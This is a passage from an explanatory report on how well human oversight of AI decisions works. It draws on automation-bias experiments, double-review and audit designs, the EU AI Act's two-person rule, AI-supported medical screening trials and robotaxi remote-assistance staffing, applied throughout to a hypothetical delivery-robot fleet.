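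A person who recognises a wrong answer must also be willing to reject it. Clinicians in *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024) worried that junior colleagues with the final say might not feel confident enough to overrule an AI. Recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said they often used AI output they thought was worse than their own work, and most cited efficiency to justify using AI. Supervisors in a control room could also accept answers they think are poor if they are rewarded only for answering quickly.

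### Explanations need feedback

The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference. The 2026 update found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation, but this doesn't establish that the explanation caused the difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a reason for the weak results. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice, and never showed participants the correct answers. When participants saw explanations but not the correct answers, human–AI pairs did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (−0.31). When participants saw both, pairs tended to do better (+0.30), but this estimate comes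 from only 24 results and could be due to chance.

None of the studies varied only the feedback, so the case for it remains tentative. Feedback is still a plausible requirement, because people can learn when an explanation is misleading only if they find out which answers were wrong.

Supervisors who approve an unsafe crossing may see the robot brake or hit something, but those who hold back a robot that could have crossed safely may never find out. An operator could correct this by showing them the next few seconds of video, so they can see whether the gap stayed open.

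### What radiologists did with an AI's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without adequate checking. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists who read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice, but even very experienced readers gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

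People can also lose the benefit of an accurate AI by trusting it too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Measured by agreement with five expert radiologists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its predictions didn't improve the participants' average accuracy. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

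Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. First, the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI. In the model that best fitted their answers, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, when the correct weight for each was 1. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI advice too little weight. Second, the radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A supervisor could make the second error with a robot. If both judge from the same blurred picture that a road is empty, their agreement adds little evidence, because the blur could have misled both.

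Hospital records are harder to interpret than experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, radiologists and the AI agreed on 54% of follow-up scans that there was no clot. Some radiologists may have been wrong to overrule the AI, but treatment could also have cleared the clot before the second scan.

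### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

One way to limit automation bias is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, along with other designs that made them slow down or ask for the advice. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

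Deciding first can also make people less willing to correct their own errors. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. In one version of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists always judged a patient before seeing the AI's prediction, and the researchers found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality.

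Having supervisors decide first therefore makes sense if they approve nearly everything the robot suggests, but not if they already overrule too many good suggestions. A robot that needs an answer within seconds may be unable to wait for two judgements.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Better advice may make people put in less effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to pick job applicants with strong mathematical ability. Some had no AI, while others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. They knew which kind they had.

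| AI's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Their accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent longer on the task and appeared slightly more accurate, but the one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. They had a clearer advantage on a ten-point scale that also took their confidence into account, though this result was only borderline significant. The evidence that better AI reduced the time recruiters spent is stronger than the evidence that it made their decisions worse.

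In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) draws the opposite practical lesson. Recruiters with the better AI could have been right 85% of the time by accepting every recommendation, so using their own judgement lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. He also notes that one group read that its AI had performed "very well", while the other read that its AI had performed "well". This wording might have affected their effort more than the stated accuracy did.

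Even recruiters with the almost perfect AI overruled it in about 15% of cases. The results therefore give little reason to install a worse model in a robot to keep its supervisor alert. An operator would do better to let the good model handle the cases it gets right and have people handle the rest.

### When to split the cases

Agarwal and colleagues used their experimental data to calculate who should handle each case. In their solution, the AI or a radiologist decided most cases alone, and few went to a radiologist who could see the AI's answer. Even when the calculation treated a missed diagnosis as extremely serious, a person needed to be involved in only about half the cases. Compared with sending every case to an unaided radiologist, the best split reduced both errors and the time people spent. These results are calculated, and nobody ran the system in a hospital.

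The calculation applies to any group of cases that the machine can identify in advance. With invented figures for the delivery fleet:

| Robot's confidence | Robot alone | Person alone | Person who sees the robot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| Low | 70% | 90% | 87% |

If half the cases fall into each row, having the person and the robot work together on every case gives an average accuracy of 92.5%. Leaving the confident cases to the robot and giving the others to a person who doesn't see its answer gives 94.5%, with half as much human work. Working together is better only when the last column has the highest figure, as it did for the bird pictures. Learning to defer, described earlier, can find less obvious groups of cases to hand over.

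Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tested assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone, but with so few results it could be due to chance. The 2026 update also linked division of labour with better results, though other differences between the experiments could explain the link.

A person and a machine gain more from working together when each has information the other lacks. In the X-ray experiment, giving radiologists the patient's clinical history improved their accuracy, while the AI's prediction did not. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, found a similar benefit when recruiters saw reports of AI-conducted interviews. Candidates they shortlisted passed the final human interview more often than those shortlisted from résumés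 alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. Both estimates are imprecise, and two of the researchers work for the company micro1. The results still suggest that a robot should send what the supervisor can't see, such as a distance reading or how long the road has been clear. It could also offer its suggested paths without marking the one it prefers, because advice from an unsure AI made radiologists worse.

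### When a second checker adds nothing

An operator may want a second person to check the first one's answers. If each catches 70% of errors independently, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and catch 91%. But each may relax because of the other. If the first catches only 55%, and the second catches only 35% of what remains, together they catch

55% + 45% × 35% = 71%

This is about what one careful person would have caught alone, at twice the cost.

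Even a second checker who stays attentive can miss errors that the video doesn't show. Suppose a slow link hides a fifth of all errors. Two people who each catch 70% of all errors then each catch 87.5% of the visible ones. Together they catch 98% of the visible errors, but only 79% of all errors. For a robot with a poor connection, a better picture might therefore help more than another person.

Psychologists call reduced effort in a group social loafing. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* also lists diffusion of responsibility, where nobody feels fully answerable for an outcome, as a risk of combining people and AI. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to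 follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them.

The psychologist Dietlind Cymek later isolated the effect of having a partner. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared responsibility for monitoring an automated process checked it less often and found fewer of its failures than people who worked alone. The partners worked at the same time, so knowing that someone else is checking can reduce effort even if neither person sees the other's answers.

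A machine can have the same effect as a human partner. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, asked people to inspect circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had already checked and marked. The robot missed five defects. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups inspected almost all of each board, took their time and reported high effort. The people working with the robot seem to have looked at some defects without noticing them. An operator could not have detected this from records of their working time.

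A second check is still useful after a drop from 84% to 66%. If the first checker caught 84% of errors and the second caught 66% of the rest, together they would catch about 95%. The crew and inspection experiments suggest that the gain sometimes only shrinks but can also disappear completely, as in the crew experiment. Both were laboratory experiments that used frequent faults, so an operator needs to measure the gain in its own control room.

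### Blind review, sequential review and random audit

In blind double review, two people answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. In sequential review, the second person sees the first answer and confirms or changes it. In a random audit, someone rechecks randomly chosen answers, usually after the robot has acted on them.

The imaginary fleet's supervisors answer 120 requests an hour, or 1,440 in a twelve-hour day. Suppose that 2% of these answers are wrong, that answering a request again takes 90 seconds, and that confirming an answer already on the screen takes 30 seconds.

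| Method | Extra work per day | Independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind double review | 36 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | Highest, though both see the same picture | Slow and expensive |
| Sequential review | 12 hours | Low, because the first answer influences the second | May turn into routine approval |
| Random audit of 5% | 1.8 hours | High, if the auditor doesn't see the original answer | Usually too late for the case under review |

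Blind double review could reduce undetected errors from about 29 a day to fewer than one if the answers were yes or no and the two people made unrelated mistakes. Hard cases would probably mislead both, so the real gain would be smaller. Double review would also raise the fleet's workload from 3 people's worth of requests to 6, and six supervisors could no longer keep up. Each robot would wait for the slower of two answers. Double review makes more sense for a medical scan that can wait until the afternoon than for a robot at a crossing.

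A random audit can't prevent most errors, but it shows whether supervisors are making more of them. If a share e of answers are wrong and the auditor always recognises an error,

chance of finding at least one error in n answers = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 2% of answers are wrong, the auditor must check 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At 72 answers a day, that takes just over two days. Over 20 days, the auditor would check 1,440 answers and could estimate the error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. If auditors recognise only 70% of errors, the measured rate will be 1.4% instead of 2%. The operator could detect these missed errors by adding some answers it knows to be wrong.

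The sample should include some crossings that robots made without asking. An operator can also audit a larger share of approvals to cross than of instructions to wait, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when calculating the overall rate.

Audits may also make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-related errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An operator should record each checker's results separately, because a shared score would let one person rely on the other. For the delivery fleet, random audits of ordinary answers and blind double review of a few dangerous ones, such as telling a robot to cross a road against a signal, would probably achieve the most for the effort.

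### The European rule that requires two people

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The provider must also supply the system in a way that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias. In the crew experiment, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing problems that the automation failed to report, so awareness addresses only part of the problem.

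Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd to a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. European or national law can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work where it considers two checks disproportionate. The rule doesn't apply when an operator checks whether a road is clear for a delivery robot.

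The Act's high-risk duties have not yet started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the two-person rule because it covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification.

Because both people must confirm a match, the rule can prevent many false identifications. If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, 9% get through. If the second person instead accepts 80% of the false matches the first has confirmed, 24% get through, so the second check removes only a fifth of the first person's errors. Requiring two confirmations also loses more correct matches than requiring one. If each person independently confirms 90% of correct matches, both confirm 81%.

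The value of the second check depends largely on what "separately" means in practice. Under the Act's recitals, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of the separate verifications could be enough. The Act doesn't require anyone to hide the first person's answer from the second, or to measure how much the second check adds. The experiments support a strict reading, in which both people judge the images before either learns the other's decision. Even then, both start from a match that the software proposed, so the software may mislead both in the same way.

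### Green's criticism and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that, like this law, require human oversight of algorithms, and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also argues that the requirements make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because responsibility seems to rest with a person who can't prevent the harm. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could then review and reject the plan.

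Johann Laux accepts much of the evidence but still supports human oversight. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers will fail, just as democracies are designed on the assumption that officials will. His principles include limited terms, collective decisions and ways to hold overseers accountable. On the experimental evidence, collective decisions are the weakest of these unless members judge independently before they confer.

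Another reply is that oversight can work if it meets four conditions, which Sterz and colleagues (2024) list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate access to information, self-control and suitable intentions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, describes its own workflow as in line with these conditions. When a robot has a weak connection, the first two can fail at any moment, however well trained the supervisor is, because a command may arrive too late to change the outcome or the picture may freeze and leave the supervisor without adequate information.

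Green's criticism is strongest where the machine is more accurate than the person, because the 2024 meta-analysis found that human-AI pairs did worse than the machine alone in such cases. It is weaker where a supervisor can recognise things a small model may miss, such as police tape or a parade. This advantage doesn't guarantee that supervisors help, so an operator could test them before launch using recorded decisions with known outcomes. The test would measure how many wrong decisions they correct and how many right ones they overturn, separately for good and poor video.

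## Medical screening trials in which software sets the human workload

Breast screening programmes can find out later which cancers everyone missed, because cancer registries record cases that appear in women whose mammograms (breast X-rays) looked normal. Operators of robot fleets can rarely do this. Screening programmes also read enough images to measure rare errors. In most of Europe two radiologists read every mammogram, and several recent trials have used software to decide whether each image needs two readers, one or none.

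### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by software called Transpara. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined the number of radiologists who read it. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If the software failed to produce a score, which happened in fewer than 1% of cases, two radiologists read the images as usual.

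Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images without them. Only people with more than two years' experience could read alone. In both halves of the trial, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, which made this sequential rather than blind double review.

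*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for the whole trial. The last row, on cancers that appeared between screenings, comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With software | Double reading without software |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
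| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. The small rise in recalls could be due to chance.

The saving was possible because the score separated the cases so well. Lång and colleagues give a breakdown for the first 39,996 women in the software group:

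| Risk score | Share of examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 16% | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 76% | 6 | About 5,000 |

The programme could move the cut-off. If two people had also read the examinations that scored 8 or 9, the saving at this stage of the trial would have fallen from 44% to about 37%. If nobody had read those that scored 1 to 7, the saving would have risen to more than 80%, but screening would have missed six cancers that radiologists found.

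The software flagged the riskiest 1% or so of examinations, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 39% of them. Hernström and colleagues argue that this shows why a radiologist should make the final decision. At the interim stage, recalling every flagged woman would have increased total recalls by about a third.

### Cancers that appeared between screenings

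Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more isn't enough to show that patients benefit. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which appear between a normal result and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without.

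The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if the trial showed that it caused at most 20% more interval cancers. The measured ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The method passed because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20, but the interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that the software reduced interval cancers. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, notes that the trial was too small to test for a reduction and covered one screening round with one make of mammography machine.

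Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, did rise significantly:

with software = 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without software = 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of this rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the software group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. How much the rise matters to patients therefore depends on what kinds of extra cancer were found. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ (not spread into surrounding tissue). The lowest-grade form of the main in situ cancer, which is the least likely to become dangerous, did not increase.

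MASAI is good evidence that a programme can cut second readings in this way without finding fewer cancers. It is weaker evidence that cutting second readings is harmless in itself, because radiologists in the software group also had risk scores and marks to guide them. Lång and colleagues showed them the scores hoping that low scores would reduce false alarms and high scores would make them look harder. An operator who copied the reduced staffing but not the guidance would be running a system that MASAI did not test.

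A software update could also change the workload. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which readers had missed or which had not yet become visible, so more than half of these would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rules.

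### The German study and its missing randomisation

In Germany's PRAIM study, two readers still examined every mammogram, but software influenced how they spent their time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

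The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, left about 42% to the radiologists without classifying them, and rated the remaining 1.5% as highly suspicious. It showed an alert for these only if the radiologist had already judged the images to be clear. Radiologists therefore formed their own opinion before seeing the alert, as in the experiments on deciding first.

The alert appeared for 2,233 examinations in the software group. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the alerts that radiologists rejected. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among examinations tagged as normal, but this required 1,905 recalls.

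After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with the software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program had a better zoom. This left the comparison group with more of the suspicious cases. The researchers found this while collecting data and had to change their analysis.

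| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted figures account for which radiologists read each examination and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They can't fully account for unrecorded factors, such as a radiologist's first impression of an untagged image. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on a comparison in which the software should have made no difference, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain. MASAI avoids this problem because a computer assigned the examinations at random.

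The people who run a robot fleet could easily make the same mistake. If supervisors use a new assistance tool only for easy requests, the tool will appear to make them faster and more accurate even if it has no effect.

### Images that nobody reads

PRAIM recorded reading times, which show that counting readings can exaggerate the time saved. In the software group, radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Skipping the tagged examinations would have cut readings by 59% but reading time by only about 46%. MASAI didn't measure time, and most of the second readings it removed were of low-risk images, so the time saved may also be less than its 44% reduction in readings.

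Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested a similar policy in practice but had different results for recalls. According to the abstract reproduced by cancer.fr, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2%, but recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the trial's limit. Recalls increased with ordinary mammograms but not with three-dimensional scans. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed the same. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different procedures in different countries. Still, an operator who plans to stop checking some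 cases should test the plan on live work, because a calculation from old records leaves out how people will handle the remaining cases.

Britain is taking a more cautious approach. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a trial of nearly 700,000 women in which a specialist will still see every scan, though most scans may need only one specialist instead of two.

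### Tuberculosis screening with portable X-rays

Tuberculosis screening often takes place in villages that lack the good networks and ample computing power of hospitals that read mammograms. Health workers can now carry a small X-ray unit to a village and analyse the images with software on a computer beside it. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has accepted such software in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over. The software scores each X-ray, and people who score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, so the threshold sets the laboratory's workload.

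*Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) compared five software products on 23,954 people in Dhaka, all of whom had a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Every product did better than the local radiologists, and each could have halved the number of laboratory tests while catching at least 90% of cases. At that level of detection, the best product cleared about 74% of people without the disease.

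About 15% of the people screened in Dhaka had tuberculosis. In a village survey the share might be 1%, so many more people would have to be screened to find each case. The middle row of the table below applies the best Dhaka result to 10,000 villagers, 100 of whom have the disease. The accuracies in the other two rows are invented.

| Threshold | Cases caught | Healthy people cleared | Laboratory tests | Tests per case found |
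|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 60% | 4,055 | 43 |
| Middle | 90 | 74% | 2,664 | 30 |
| High | 75 | 90% | 1,065 | 14 |

The averages in the last column don't show how many more tests it takes to find the final few cases. Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 15 more people, with about 107 extra tests for each person found. Lowering it from middle to low finds five more, with about 278 extra tests for each. A laboratory that can run 20 tests a day would need 53 days for the high threshold and 203 for the low one, so people who are ill would wait longer for their results. As with a robot's escalation threshold, this delay is part of the burden of each check.

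John, Abdulkarim and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in the field in *Comparing tuberculosis symptom screening to chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*. They took a portable X-ray system that works without mains electricity to 66 screening camps in rural Nigeria. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would have cut the number of people sent for testing because of their score by 42%, from 769 to 447 out of 5,297. The higher threshold would still have caught 76 of the 85 cases the team found. However, people with symptoms were also supposed to be tested, and the team collected only 1,021 samples although more than 3,000 people reported a symptom. The team probably missed some cases, so the true detection rate could be lower.

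No single score threshold for sending people to further testing suits every place. In *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis in rural South Africa* (2021), Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues chose a low threshold after a pilot and screened 9,914 people. Of the 99 found to have tuberculosis, 78 had no symptoms and were tested only because of the software's score. A newer version of the software was better at ruling out tuberculosis in healthy people. An operator who updates the software should repeat the pilot, because the same score may no longer indicate the same risk.

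### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Poor images can create work for people even when the software is accurate. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied this in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses at 11 Thai clinics photographed patients' eyes, and Google's software checked the photographs for damage caused by diabetes. Previously, patients could wait weeks for a specialist to examine their photographs.

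The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images because their quality was too low. Many clinics had no properly dark room to take them in. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. The quality check therefore worked as a second escalation threshold. It protected patients from unreliable answers, but it also sent people to scarce specialists because of bad lighting.

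The software also ran on remote computers. Uploading images could take 60 to 90 seconds, which slowed the queue. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and the nurses screened 100 patients instead of the expected 200. Running the software on the device would have removed the need to upload images, but it would not have fixed the bad lighting.

Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) later reported better results in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, which followed 7,651 Thai patients. The software caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and both raised false alarms about equally often. Almost a third of patients still needed a referral, for reasons including suspected disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight.

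Offline screening is also possible, though there is less evidence for it. In 2019, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues screened 213 people in Mumbai with software that ran entirely on a smartphone. It found all 15 who needed referral and correctly cleared 88% of the others. Because there were only 15 such cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 78%.

An immediate result may also make patients more likely to act on it. In a randomised trial in Rwanda (2022), Mathenge and colleagues gave some patients a result from software on the spot, while others waited several days for a human grader. Among patients who needed a referral, 51.5% of those given an immediate result went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. A second check that delays the result could therefore reduce attendance even as it corrects errors.

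### Do clinicians lose skill?

Clinics offer some evidence on Bainbridge's warning about fading skills, which is hard to test in short laboratory experiments. The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI improves performance is strongest for colonoscopy and breast screening.

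*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software that highlights growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

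The fall is larger than chance would easily explain, but loss of skill isn't the only possible cause, since something else may have changed between the two periods the study compared. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with the software, up from 795. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The detection rate with the software was only 25.3%, below the unaided rate in the first period. Since the software normally raises detection, this suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, though perhaps long enough to get into the habit of waiting for the software's highlights.

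MASAI can't settle whether radiologists who work with the software get worse at reading without it. Before each session, its radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to use the software, so they did about half their sessions unaided throughout the trial. This practice would have helped them keep their skills, and radiologists at a clinic that used the software for every patient wouldn't get it. Their performance with the software may have improved during the trial. The increase in detection was 20% in the interim analysis and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to use the software and trusted it more. Such an improvement wouldn't rule out a decline in their unaided reading.

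An operator could also use random assignment, for example by hiding the robot's suggested answer in a random tenth of the delivery fleet's 1,440 daily requests. Ten days would then produce 1,440 unaided answers, about as many cases as in the whole Polish comparison. Repeating this every few months would give supervisors regular practice and, if someone checked the answers, would show whether unaided accuracy was falling.

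### Rare harms and decisions within seconds

Even a trial as large as MASAI can miss a rare harm. If a type of failure never occurred among the 53,043 women in the software group, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 17,700 (3 ÷ 53,043). That rate might be acceptable for women screened every two years. The delivery fleet makes 12,000 crossing decisions in a twelve-hour day, so at that rate it would have almost five failures a week.

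The trials also provide little evidence about live supervision. Mammograms can wait for days, and thousands of them don't become urgent at once, as robots' requests for help might in a storm. In PRAIM, radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on an examination that triggered the safety alert, while a robot that has misread a gap in the traffic may need help within three seconds.

The results carry over better to reviewing decisions afterwards, when the reviewer has time. Reviewing each of the fleet's 12,000 daily crossing decisions once, at 30 seconds each, would take 100 hours a day. If software scored the recordings instead, two people could each examine the riskiest 7% and one person could examine a random 1% of the rest, which would take about 15 hours in total. The random sample would find errors that the software had scored as safe, but only slowly. If errors were as rare among the lower-risk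 crossings as cancers were among mammograms that scored 1 to 7, the sample would contain about one every six weeks.

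## Staffing records and rules for driverless vehicles, drones and robots

Operators of driverless vehicles have published nothing comparable to the breast-screening trials. The fullest account of their staffing comes from letters to Edward Markey, an American senator. In February 2026 he asked seven companies who helps their vehicles remotely, how often and from where. His office released the replies in one file, which begins with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Aurora makes self-driving lorries.

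These letters are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can check few of the figures. The companies' vehicles also carry far more computing power than a delivery robot does. An operator of small robots can therefore learn more from how the companies organise the work than from how many people they employ.

### Waymo's shared pool

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the fleet at 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 for each agent on duty.

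The ratio of vehicles in use to agents is lower, because some of those vehicles are charging, being cleaned or parked. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour, roughly 1,600 cars are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. At 20 miles an hour, the estimate falls to 17 per agent.

The agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request. An available agent answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to a common pool. This is the shared queue described earlier, run across four sites in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If one site fails, the software reassigns its work to another.

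Agents must pass a test for each type of request before they can answer it. For the simplest requests, they check whether a cabin is clean or occupied, and for harder ones they suggest a path around an obstacle. This system lets new staff start on easy requests, but it can also cause delays. If only 20 of the 70 agents could suggest paths, a car that needed one might wait while the other 50 were free. A senior Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing.

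About half the agents work in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American sites and 250 for those abroad. A round trip therefore takes 0.2 seconds longer from the Philippines, and a car at 25 miles an hour travels about 2 metres in that time. The extra delay would matter for remote driving, but it matters less for advice that takes several seconds to give, provided that the car checks whether the advice still applies when it arrives. Waymo's letter does not report the worst delays, which cannot be worked out from a median.

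### When staff are busy or nobody answers

Zoox, which runs robotaxis without steering wheels, writes in its letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are. When they are too busy, it can call in more staff, move requests to another centre or offer fewer robotaxis to passengers. The last option limits new requests, as keeping delivery robots at the depot does, but it doesn't help vehicles that are already stuck.

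If no specialist responds to a request from one of Aurora's lorries, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Under the company's safety requirements, a missing answer should not affect safety. This is even more important for a small robot, because its link is more likely to fail.

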